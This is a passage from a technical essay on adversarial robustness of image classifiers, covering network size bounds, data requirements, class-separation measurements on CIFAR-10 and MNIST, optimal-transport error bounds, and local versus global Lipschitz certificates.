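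The network size needed depends on the perturbation radius divided by r, the largest radius that any classifier can guarantee at every training input. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) calls this ratio ρ and covers its full range from 0 to 1, mainly for ℓ2 perturbations. The table shows how many parameters are enough, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the weights needed to read the input. In the middle row, the network may make an arbitrarily small share of errors.

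| Ratio ρ | Range for CIFAR-10's N and d | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | Up to 0.00000007 | √N |
| Up to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.0036 | N · d^(1/4) · √ρ |
| Up to 1 | Up to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

A network needs about √N parameters to fit N inputs without any robustness, so in the first row robustness costs nothing extra. But that row covers only minute perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ attack has a ratio of about 0.29. At an ℓ2 ratio of 0.3, the formula in the last row gives 3.8 billion parameters. (Li and colleagues' figure of Nd is smaller partly because they count only nonzero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices.)

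Kim and colleagues also prove that for some datasets, the first layer needs at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units. One such dataset has an input with label −1 at the origin and an input with label +1 at distance 1 along each of the d axes. The separation distance is 1, so r = 1/2 and the required radius is ρ/2. A first layer with m units responds to at most m independent directions, and moving an input orthogonally to all of them doesn't change the network's output.

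Each +1 input must be at least ρ from the origin, measured in the directions that the layer can detect. Otherwise, an attacker could move the input and the origin by less than ρ/2 each and make them identical to the network. There are d of these distances, one for each axis, and their squares add up to at most m by a standard fact about projections, so m ≥ ρ²d.

With CIFAR-10's dimensions, a dataset of this kind needs at least 277 first-layer units (about 850,000 weights) at ρ = 0.3 and 2,489 units (7.6 million weights) at ρ = 0.9. For ℓ∞ attacks with a ratio above 1/2, some datasets need as many first-layer units as there are input values. The usual attack on SVHN is in this range, with a ratio of 0.66, but the usual attack on CIFAR-10 is not.

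Ordinary networks can meet these lower limits, and the upper limits may far exceed what most datasets need. The network that Béthune and colleagues trained on random labels, with about 4.3 million weights, was robust at 91% of its training images at a radius of 36/255. Size is therefore unlikely to prevent networks from fitting benchmark training sets robustly at the usual radii.

### Exponentially large networks for new images

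Classifying new images robustly could take a much larger network. Li and colleagues agree with Yang and colleagues that separated classes have a perfectly robust classifier, whose score is based on the distances to the classes. But they find that, for arbitrary separated classes, the network size needed to approximate such a score everywhere it matters grows exponentially with d, even without an attacker, because the classes can have very intricate shapes.

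That can't be true of photographs, since ordinary networks of moderate size classify them accurately. Li and colleagues therefore constructed classes that are easy to tell apart until an attacker is present:

1. Take a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with neighbouring positions at least 2r apart, and put one input at each position.
2. Choose the label of each input arbitrarily, for example by flipping a coin.
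3. Set the last coordinate slightly above 1/2 if the label is +1 and slightly below 1/2 if it is −1.

A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors. The classes are also r-separated, because inputs with different labels have different grid positions. But an attacker can set the last coordinate to 1/2 with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the grid position alone, which in effect requires it to store all the coin flips.

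If r = 0.1, each side of the grid can have five positions. The network must then memorize 25 coin flips for d = 3, about 9.8 million for d = 11 and more than 10^2,146 for d = 3,072. A network with few parameters can't produce every possible set of answers. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. For ReLU networks, it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. The number of parameters must therefore grow exponentially with d, and Li and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the network may fail on a small fixed share of the inputs.

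The theorem shows that neither separation nor having classes that are easy to tell apart without an attacker is enough to guarantee a robust network of reasonable size. It doesn't show that photographs need an exponentially large network. Large features in photographs, such as the shape of an animal, are systematically related to the label, unlike the large features in the construction (the grid position). A network can use this regularity instead of memorizing each image.

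Images may also vary in only k independent ways, where k is much smaller than d. Li and colleagues prove that the size of a sufficient network is then roughly exponential in k instead of d, provided that the attacker's images vary in the same limited ways. They also prove a lower bound of order

(2r · √(d/k))^(−k/2).

For CIFAR-10, 2r is 0.212 and d is 3,072, so this expression exceeds 1 only if k is more than about 138. The estimates of k that Bubeck and Sellke cite are much lower, slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If k is similar for CIFAR-10, the lower bound is uninformative. The upper bound is uninformative too, because even for k = 10 it allows more than 10^28 parameters.

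Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that robust accuracy falls on new images because practical networks are too small, not because of the training algorithms that Yang and colleagues blame. By training with the test images, Yang and colleagues showed that a network of ordinary size can be robust at those 10,000 images. This doesn't settle the question, because the conjecture concerns all the images that could occur.

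### Needing more training data

A large enough network could still fail to learn robust labels from the available examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), studies a problem in which one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. Each input is a fixed list θ of d numbers, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The learner doesn't know θ.

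Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The learner can use one training input with label +1 as its weights w and classify a new input x by the sign of w · x. For new inputs with label +1, this score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights are mostly noise, the score falls by about 20,300, and the classifier is almost always wrong. If the learner instead averages 25 training inputs, each multiplied by its label, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the score's standard deviation is about 700, so the classifier is almost always right.

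The learner needs about σ² examples to reduce the noise in each weight to the size of the entries of θ. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy if σ is at most of order d^(1/4), and at that level σ² is of order √d. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a corresponding lower bound of order √d examples for robust learning. For inputs with 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

Unlike the example of Tsipras and colleagues, this one has a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Someone who knew θ could use it as the weights, and the average score under attack would still be ten standard deviations above zero. The two normal distributions overlap far too little to explain the result.

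#### A trade-off caused by too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs when data is limited. They study noiseless linear regression where the best linear rule has no error on unaltered or perturbed inputs. Adding perturbed training inputs with correct targets can still make the learned rule worse.

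For example, suppose the correct rule is x₁ + x₃ and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many rules fit this input, and a common choice is the one with the smallest weights, which is (0, 0, 1). Now suppose the attacker can change the input to (1, 1, 0), which also has target 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (1/2, 1/2, 1), whereas the correct weights are (1, 0, 1).

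The perturbed input improves the first weight but worsens the second. If x₁ has variance 1 in new inputs and x₂ has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With enough varied training inputs, only the correct rule would fit, and the trade-off would disappear. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that, in a related problem, the gap in ordinary error between robust and standard training shrinks as the training set grows.

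Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training with unlabelled inputs. The method trains an ordinary model, then searches for a robust model whose predictions stay close to the ordinary model's on the unlabelled inputs. In the example, x₂ varies much more than x₁ across those inputs, so changing the second weight would alter the predictions more than changing the first. The resulting weights, (10/11, 1/11, 1), fit both training inputs and have an average squared error of only 0.09.

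Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training improves robustness in noiseless linear regression without increasing ordinary error. They also report that it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy for neural networks on CIFAR-10, compared with adversarial training methods alone. Yang and colleagues used robust self-training without the unlabelled images, so their experiments didn't test whether adding unlabelled data helps.

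### What separation guarantees about learning

If separation limited the number of examples that a smooth classifier needs, it would help show that accurate smooth classifiers can be learned, as well as that they exist. Béthune and colleagues prove two results about learning. The first is that, as the number of training examples grows, the lowest training loss that a 1-Lipschitz score can achieve approaches the lowest possible test loss. This holds for any bounded set of inputs and any Lipschitz loss, but the result doesn't give the number of examples needed.

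The second result does give a number, for classifiers that predict a label only when a 1-Lipschitz score is at least m or at most −m and otherwise give no answer. Such classifiers can assign every combination of labels to a set of points only if the points are at least 2m apart, because the score can't change from m to −m over a shorter distance. When they are, half the difference between the distances to the two groups of points, one for each label, is a suitable score. The VC dimension is therefore the largest number of points, all at least 2m apart, that fit into the set of possible inputs X.

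For inputs with n values, Béthune and colleagues prove that this number is at most

(3/m)^n · vol(X)/vol(B),

where vol is volume and B is the ball of radius 1. The number of examples that guarantees a low test error grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so Béthune and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be as large as one likes without overfitting, provided that the margin m is suitable.

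This guarantee is vacuous for CIFAR-10. The measured separation of at least 0.212 allows a margin of m = 0.106. The set of all images with values between 0 and 1 has volume 1, but the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about 10^−3,466. The bound therefore exceeds 10^7,900, while the dataset has 50,000 training images.

A tighter proof wouldn't help much. There are 5^3072, or about 10^2,147, images in which every value is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Any two of them differ by at least 1/4 in some value, so a 1-Lipschitz score can assign them any combination of labels with a margin of 0.106. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that some problems for which a robust classifier exists require exponentially many examples. They also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier never needs more than exponentially many under ℓ∞ attacks on bounded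 inputs.

The requirement is smaller if the data have a low intrinsic dimension. Von Luxburg and Bousquet connected classification in metric spaces to finding a Lipschitz function that agrees with the labels. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, proved error bounds for classifiers based on such functions, and the bounds depend on the doubling dimension of the data. A set has doubling dimension at most k if 2^k balls of half the radius can cover the part of the set inside any ball.

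In ℓ∞, every image is within 0.5 of a uniform grey image. Halving this radius three times gives 0.0625, which is less than m = 0.106, so a ball of this radius can contain at most one of a set of points that are 2m apart. Covering the images with such balls takes at most (2^k)³ = 8^k of them, so the VC dimension is at most 8^k. This bound is less than 50,000 only if k is 5 or lower, and it is about 1 billion for k = 10. Ordinary networks classify photographs accurately after training on far fewer images, so photographs must have regularities that neither separation nor a moderately low dimension captures.

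## What distances between sampled images show about the classes themselves

The separation argument uses distances between the images in a dataset to draw a conclusion about whole classes, including images nobody has collected. These distances are not good evidence that the classes are separated, because classes that are not separated can produce them too. Yang and colleagues ran a check that shows this, in which they gave every image in their four datasets a random label and measured the separation again.

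### Random labels are separated too

The table compares the results, all in ℓ∞, with those for the true labels. The train-train mean is the average distance from a training image to the closest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | 2ε | Train-train minimum, true labels | Train-train minimum, random labels | Test-train minimum, random labels | Train-train mean, true labels | Train-train mean, random labels |
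|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.290 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.102 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

When the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are assigned at random, images with different labels are still more than 2ε apart. The minimum distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.125, twice the 2ε that the separation argument requires at ε = 0.031. The distance-based classifier from the existence proof therefore gives all 50,000 training images their random labels, and no attack within ε can change them. But every classifier averages 10% accuracy on new images with random labels.

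Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.098 from any training image with a different random label, which is also more than 2ε. So unless two test images with different random labels are within 2ε of each other (the study doesn't report distances between test images), some robust classifier gives all 60,000 images their random labels. The existence proof therefore shows that someone who already knows the labels can fit these images robustly. The same would be true if the labels were meaningless, so the proof isn't evidence that anyone could classify a new image.

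The theorem is about supports, so this doesn't contradict it. When labels are random, any image could receive any label, so all ten classes have the same support and the distance between them is zero. The smallest distance measured in the sample is 0.125 only because the sample is small compared with the number of possible images. A sample minimum can't be less than the distance between the supports, and it can only stay the same or fall as the sample grows.

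Measurements with the true labels also depend on sample size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports minimum ℓ∞ distances of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10 in subsets of 10,000 images, with duplicates and corrupted images removed. Yang and colleagues measured 0.737 and 0.212 in the full training sets. The full CIFAR-10 training set has five times as many images and 25 times as many pairs, so it is likely to contain a closer pair. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the minimum would level off above 0.062 or keep falling as the sample grows.

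#### What the true labels add

Yang and colleagues instead emphasize that the minimum distance between differently labeled images is much larger with the true labels than with random ones. They conclude that images of different classes are further apart than images of the same class. The minima support this. Any two CIFAR-10 training images less than 0.212 apart must belong to the same true class, and at least one such pair exists, because the minimum with random labels is 0.125. If the true labels had nothing to do with pixel distances, the closest pairs would usually have different labels.

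However, the effect on CIFAR-10 is mostly confined to the closest pairs. The mean distance to a differently labelled image is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones, a difference of less than 1%. On MNIST the difference is larger, and the true-label mean of 0.990 is close to the maximum possible distance of 1, because images of two different digits nearly always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other.

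SVHN and Restricted ImageNet fail the test when the labels are random. The closest pair of SVHN training images with different random labels is 0.012 apart, or about three brightness steps. In Restricted ImageNet the distance is zero, which Yang and colleagues attribute to photographs that appear several times in the dataset. Two copies normally share a true label, but random labelling gives them different labels eight times out of nine. The separation test can therefore detect bad labels if the dataset contains near-copies. Without near-copies, as on CIFAR-10, even labels that are 90% wrong can pass.

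### Distance from the wrong classes

The separation figures don't measure how far a test image is from its own class, but the random labels provide some indirect evidence. With ten equally common random labels, the closest training image to a test image has a different label nine times out of ten. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the closest training image with a different random label is 0.475, so the average distance to the closest training image, whatever its label, must be about the same or slightly less. The average distance to the closest training image of a wrong class is 0.479. Either the closest training image often belongs to a wrong class, or the right class is usually closer by only a tiny amount. In both cases, ℓ∞ distance is a weak guide to the label of a CIFAR-10 test image, although every training image of a wrong class is at least 0.220 away.

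In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues say that for a distance to be a reliable guide to class, every image must be closer to all other images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier could label every image correctly from one labelled example of each class. Constructing the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

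Pixel distances do not reliably indicate whether two images belong to the same class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch easily recognizable. Pixel distances can still satisfy separation, which is a much weaker property because it allows an image to be further from most of its own class than from some images of another.

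The minimum distance is also a poor guide to choosing the perturbation radius for training a network. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports the accuracy of networks trained at different radii and compares those radii with ε_min, a radius derived from the separation of the dataset. Overall accuracy was best at about twice ε_min on simple two-dimensional data and at less than a fifth of ε_min on CIFAR-10, whereas it should peak at ε_min if separation were what limited it. The paper suggests that networks are hard to train for robustness at the large radii that ℓ∞ separation allows in high dimensions, and calls for tests with other distances and kinds of model.

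### Separation in ℓ2

Yang and colleagues measured only ℓ∞ distances, whereas most 1-Lipschitz classifiers certify ℓ2 radii. For any difference v between two images with d values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞.

Two CIFAR-10 images that are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ can therefore be from 0.212 apart in ℓ2, if they differ in a single value, to 11.7 apart, if all 3,072 values differ by 0.212. The lower distance is too small to guarantee robustness at the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so ℓ2 distances have to be measured directly.

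*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* gives the smallest distances between classes in both norms. The traffic-sign photographs in the table fall into 43 classes.

| Dataset | Images | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Half the ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
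| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.27 | 5.24 | 2.62 |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In the CIFAR-10 sample, the smallest ℓ2 distance between images of different classes is 3.61. Half of that is nearly 13 times the usual radius of 36/255 and over four times 108/255, the largest radius at which Béthune and colleagues reported certified accuracy. The minimum for all 50,000 training images may be smaller, but it would have to be below 0.28 for two images of different classes to be too close for both to be certified at 36/255. Distances between sampled images are therefore very unlikely to explain why 1-Lipschitz networks certify only around 60% of CIFAR-10 test images at this radius.

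The ranking of the datasets by separation depends on the norm. MNIST has more than three times the separation of CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ but less in ℓ2, partly because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values that add to the distance. Traffic signs are barely separated enough for the usual ℓ∞ attack. Half their separation of 0.07 is 0.035, only just above the 0.031 that attackers use on CIFAR-10, and a larger sample could easily contain a closer pair.

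### Counting the conflicts

The minimum distance between classes depends on a single pair of images. If one pair from different classes in a dataset of 50,000 images is too close together, the dataset is not separated, but a classifier must fail to classify only one of the two robustly. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculate the minimum number of images that any classifier must fail to classify robustly.

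They take n images from each of two classes and connect two images from different classes if they are at most 2ε apart. No classifier can be right about both images in a connected pair under attack. Suppose that the largest possible set of connected pairs, with no image in more than one pair, has M members. Every classifier must then get at least M of the 2n images wrong, and the lowest possible error is

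M / (2n).

A classical theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier does exactly this well. For example, if the largest number of separate conflicting pairs among 2,000 images of each class is 100, the lowest possible error under attack is 100/4,000, or 2.5%. Finding that largest number is a simple case of optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, the cost of moving an image onto one from the other class is 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't.

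The researchers applied this method to classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. For ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

For ℓ2 attacks, the lowest possible error rises more gradually. Adversarially trained networks had errors above this minimum, and the gap grew with the radius and was especially large on CIFAR-10. Training failed to converge above a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 but worked up to 3.8 on MNIST. CIFAR-10 was harder to train on even though the distances suggest it should be easier, since an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 radius there than on MNIST to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

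A radius of 1.5 is less than half the smallest ℓ2 distance in the table above, so probably few CIFAR-10 images, if any, conflict at that radius. The difficulty in training is more likely to be finding the boundary than a lack of space for it. Bhagoji and colleagues, however, believe that training fails because a large share of the perturbed images end up close to the boundary.

#### Whether the lowest error is zero

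Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved the same result more simply and applied it to classes 3 and 5 of four datasets, including SVHN. They emphasize that the lowest possible error is above zero in some cases, so no classifier can be perfectly accurate under attack in those cases, even on the training images. Yang and colleagues cite both papers for the opposite point, that the lowest possible error is zero at typical radii.

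The two statements are compatible because they concern different radii. If no two differently labelled images are within 2ε of each other, there are no conflicting pairs and M is zero. In the original CIFAR-10 training set, ℓ∞ conflicts can't occur below a radius of 0.106, and in MNIST they can't occur below about 0.37. A lowest error of zero at the usual radius therefore follows directly from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, so it isn't independent support for the separation argument.

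With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images an attacker can move to the same point isn't enough to determine the best possible accuracy under attack. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely images, each from a different class. If the attacker can move all three to one point, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. If the attacker can move any two to a shared point, but not all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each shared point is right half the time.

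When three images lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, every two of the regions an attacker can reach from them overlap at any ℓ2 radius between 0.5 and 0.577, but no point lies in all three. This can't happen in ℓ∞, where the regions are boxes with parallel sides, because such boxes all share a point if every two of them overlap.

Dai and colleagues find the lowest possible error by solving an optimization problem with one constraint for each group of conflicting images. They also calculate upper and lower limits on this error, because large groups make the exact solution too slow to compute for big datasets. The two limits are nearly equal at the radii used in practice. The gap between adversarially trained networks and the best possible classifier was much larger with many classes than with two.

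#### The same limitation

These calculations treat the sample as the whole distribution. For randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, they would give a lowest possible error of zero at ε = 0.031, although no classifier can correctly label more than 10% of new images.

Bhagoji and colleagues also prove a theorem about normal distributions, and it makes the limitation precise. Suppose that inputs consist only of the 10,000 weak features from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with means of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. For an ℓ∞ attacker with ε up to 0.03, the lowest possible error for the distribution is

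Q(100 · (0.03 − ε)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. This is 0.1% without an attacker, 2.3% at ε = 0.01, 16% at ε = 0.02 and 50% at ε = 0.03.

But sampled inputs from these overlapping classes are almost certain to be far apart in ℓ∞. Counting the conflicts among 2,000 inputs from each class would therefore give a lowest error of zero at all of these radii, even the one where the true lowest error is 50%.

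Errors calculated from samples tend to be too low, because a classifier chosen to suit a sample does at least as well on it as the classifier that is best for the whole distribution. An error above zero on a large, representative sample is therefore evidence of a real limit on accuracy, but an error of zero can't rule one out.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

Other datasets besides SVHN and Restricted ImageNet contain identical images with different labels. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper about reducing the cost of image classification, assumes that classes are separated and supports this assumption by searching for such images. The search found 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet and none in CIFAR-10.

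These rates are at most 0.02%, so such images hardly limit a robust classifier's accuracy. But searching a sample finds a duplicate only if the sample contains both copies. A random sample of 40,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would contain both copies of only about one in a thousand duplicated images, so the share of affected images in the full dataset could be considerably higher.

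*OCCAM* describes CIFAR-10 as free of label noise, but the search does not establish this. If a photograph of a cat were labelled "dog" and the dataset contained no second copy, the search would miss the error. A measurement of separation would also miss it unless a correctly labelled image happened to be very close.

The paper also reports that Tiny ImageNet images of different classes typically have features some distance apart, where features are the numbers a trained network computes from an image. This is weaker than the separation argument requires, which is a distance greater than 2ε in pixel space, because an ordinary network's features can change a great deal when the pixels change very little.

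### Perturbations that change the true class

Tramèr and colleagues deliberately produced new images that fall between the sampled ones. They took MNIST digits and tried to change each one enough that people would see a different digit, while staying within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the original.

Their automated method compares a test image with training images of other digits, after shifting and rotating these slightly to line them up. It then changes the test image towards the closest match as far as the radius allows. The researchers applied this method to 100 test images, and one researcher also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

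| ℓ∞ radius | Successful, automated | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, but this doesn't make every radius up to 0.37 safe. People saw a different digit in about a quarter of the images altered by hand within a radius of 0.3. They all agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered images, so they were not simply guessing.

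A classifier that keeps its label fixed within 0.3 of every MNIST image is therefore wrong about some of the altered digits, although the usual definition of robust accuracy counts it as right. Similarly, a mathematically correct certificate can guarantee a label that people no longer accept. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images for that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is close to chance.

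Robust networks did worse on these images than an ordinary network. Among the altered images that people relabelled at a radius of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Networks trained to be more robust agreed with people less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than the ordinary network. The exact percentages are uncertain because people relabelled only a few dozen images.

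#### Smaller separations

The results put an upper limit on the separation between digits as people see them. If changing an image of a 3 by a distance of 0.3 turns it into a 5, the two classes are at most 0.3 apart, so r is at most 0.15. That is 1.5 times the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, compared with the 3.7 times estimated from distances in the dataset.

Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255, or 0.098, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. This is less than the 0.106 that would be safe if r were estimated from the dataset minimum. If those changes altered what the images showed, r is at most 0.049, which is about 1.6 times the usual ε of 0.031, compared with 3.4 times using the dataset minimum.

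Neither limit is below the usual radius, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion could still hold for the attacks they considered. But the wide safety margin they measured comes from the choice of images in the datasets. The limits are upper bounds, so a more skilful editor might find smaller changes with the same effect.

How much the altered digits matter to the separation argument depends on which images count as members of a class. Tramèr and colleagues point out that these digits might never occur naturally, since MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits and even an infinitely large version might not include them. If a class consists only of images that its source could produce, the supports may be as far apart as the training images, and the existence theorem applies. However, the classifier it guarantees would then keep the original image's label even on altered images that people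 see as something else. If a class includes every image that people would recognize as a 3, the smaller limits apply.

The distances are even smaller if a classifier has to classify every possible arrangement of pixels. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) shows that, as images get larger, the distance from an image to the nearest image outside its class approaches zero relative to the typical distance between images.

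#### Features that are too robust

Networks can learn to be robust at radii where the true class changes and still be accurate on new test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by modifying an example from Tsipras and colleagues. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general. But the dataset's creators leave out unusual inputs, and among those that remain, the second feature matches the class, say, 99% of the time.

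A classifier that uses only the second feature then has 99% robust accuracy on the dataset's true classes at a radius of 0.99. But an attacker can change the true class without changing the classifier's label by moving the first feature slightly more than 1/2. The researchers suggest that the number of bright pixels is like the second feature in MNIST. It is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset and can remain one under an attack at 0.4, but it is probably not very informative about handwritten digits in general.

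If a dataset has too little variety, adding more should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker could slightly shift and rotate as well as perturb. High robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, as expected if some of the perturbed digits really belong to another class. These networks agreed with people more often than robust networks trained without shifts and rotations, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than the ordinary network.

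## Whether smoothness is needed everywhere or only near the data

A classifier is robust at an image if its label stays the same within ε of that image, which depends only on the classifier's scores in that region. A 1-Lipschitz score has to change slowly everywhere, so this condition looks stricter than robustness requires.

Yang and colleagues stated their theorem for scores that are Lipschitz within a radius r of the data. They doubted the global alternative because, they wrote, the best methods for training globally constrained networks don't produce very expressive functions. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, argued that a classifier's output should be free to change sharply near a class boundary, so a global limit on its slope may be meaningless. They proposed limiting the slope only between each training image and the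 inputs within some radius of it.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a global bound can certify any finite set of inputs that a local bound can, and they trained networks that used only global bounds.

### A step and a ramp

Suppose again that one class is the point 0 and the other is the point 1. Two scores that separate them are:

- **The step**, which is −1 below 1/2 and +1 above it.
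- **The ramp**, which is x − 1/2.

The step is constant within any radius less than 1/2 around each point, so its local Lipschitz constant there is zero. But it jumps by 2 at the boundary, so it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Lassance and colleagues use a step like this to show that a function can be smooth around the data without being Lipschitz.

Replacing the step with the ramp, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, changes the scores but not the label of any input except 1/2. With either score, the labels are stable up to a distance of 1/2 from each point.

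### Turning local robustness into a global bound

The same replacement works for every robust classifier. For separated classes, the distance-based scores of Yang and colleagues already obey their bound of 1/r between any two inputs. More generally, take any classifier with two labels that keeps its label fixed within r of each data point. Its score can be of any kind, including one that jumps. Now give each input a new score, the signed distance to the classifier's decision boundary. This has three consequences:

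1. **The labels stay the same.** The sign of the new score matches the old label everywhere except on the boundary itself, where the new score is zero.
2. **The new score is globally 1-Lipschitz.** The earlier proof for signed distance functions works for any boundary and any norm.
3. **Every data point has a certificate of at least r.** The ball of radius r around a data point contains only one label, so the boundary is at least r away.

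The labels of new images don't change either, so the new classifier has the same clean accuracy and robust accuracy as the old one. Because its certificate at each input is the exact distance to the boundary, its certified robust accuracy equals its robust accuracy, apart from inputs exactly ε from the boundary. Requiring smoothness everywhere therefore doesn't lower the best possible result on any of these measures.

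With several classes, the classifier needs one score per class. The score for "cat" is the signed distance to the edge of the region where the original classifier predicts "cat", positive inside the region and negative outside. An image inside this region at distance d from the edge has a cat score of d. Every other class's region is at least d away, so every other score is at most −d, and the margin is at least 2d. Since each score is separately 1-Lipschitz, half the margin is a valid certified radius. This radius is at least d, so it covers the image's full distance to the edge, as in the two-class case.

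#### The theorem of Leino and colleagues

Leino and colleagues start from certificates instead of robustness. Let f be a binary score, S a finite set of inputs, and K(x, ε) the local Lipschitz constant of f within ε of x. Suppose that a local bound certifies every member of S, meaning that

|f(x)| > ε · K(x, ε).

They prove that some other score g, with a global Lipschitz constant K_G, gives every point x in S the same label as f and satisfies |g(x)| > ε · K_G.

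The proof first uses the midpoint argument to show that members of S with different labels are more than 2ε apart. It then divides the input space into cells, one for each member of S, so that each cell contains the inputs closest to that member. Some of the walls between cells separate members with different labels. The score g(x) is the distance from x to the nearest of these walls, divided by ε, with the sign of the label in that cell. Its global constant is at most 1/ε. Every member of S is more than ε from these walls, so |g| exceeds 1 there, which is enough. (At this step the published proof gives the distance between differently labelled members as at least ε, but its own lemma supplies the 2ε it needs.)

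The walls form the boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier for S, so g is only guaranteed to agree with f on S. Suppose f correctly labels a new image of a cat that is closer to a dog in S than to any cat in S. Then g labels it a dog, whereas the signed distance to f's own boundary keeps the correct label. The theorem is enough to show that a local bound can't raise the highest certified accuracy possible on a given dataset, as Leino and colleagues conclude. The signed-distance argument extends this conclusion to images outside the dataset.

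The version for several classes gives the predicted class a score equal to the distance to the decision boundary divided by ε, and gives every other class a score of zero. The difference between any two scores then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, so a certificate based on this difference covers the full distance to the boundary. The half-margin rule, which treats each score separately, would certify only half that distance.

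### One constant but many radii

Under a global Lipschitz bound, the certified radius at each input depends on that input's own margin, even if the closest pair of images with different labels sets the constant for the whole dataset. Suppose the point 0 has one label and the points 1 and 10 have the other. The score x − 1/2 has Lipschitz constant 1, and it certifies a radius of 1/2 at the points 0 and 1, and a radius of 9.5 at the point 10.

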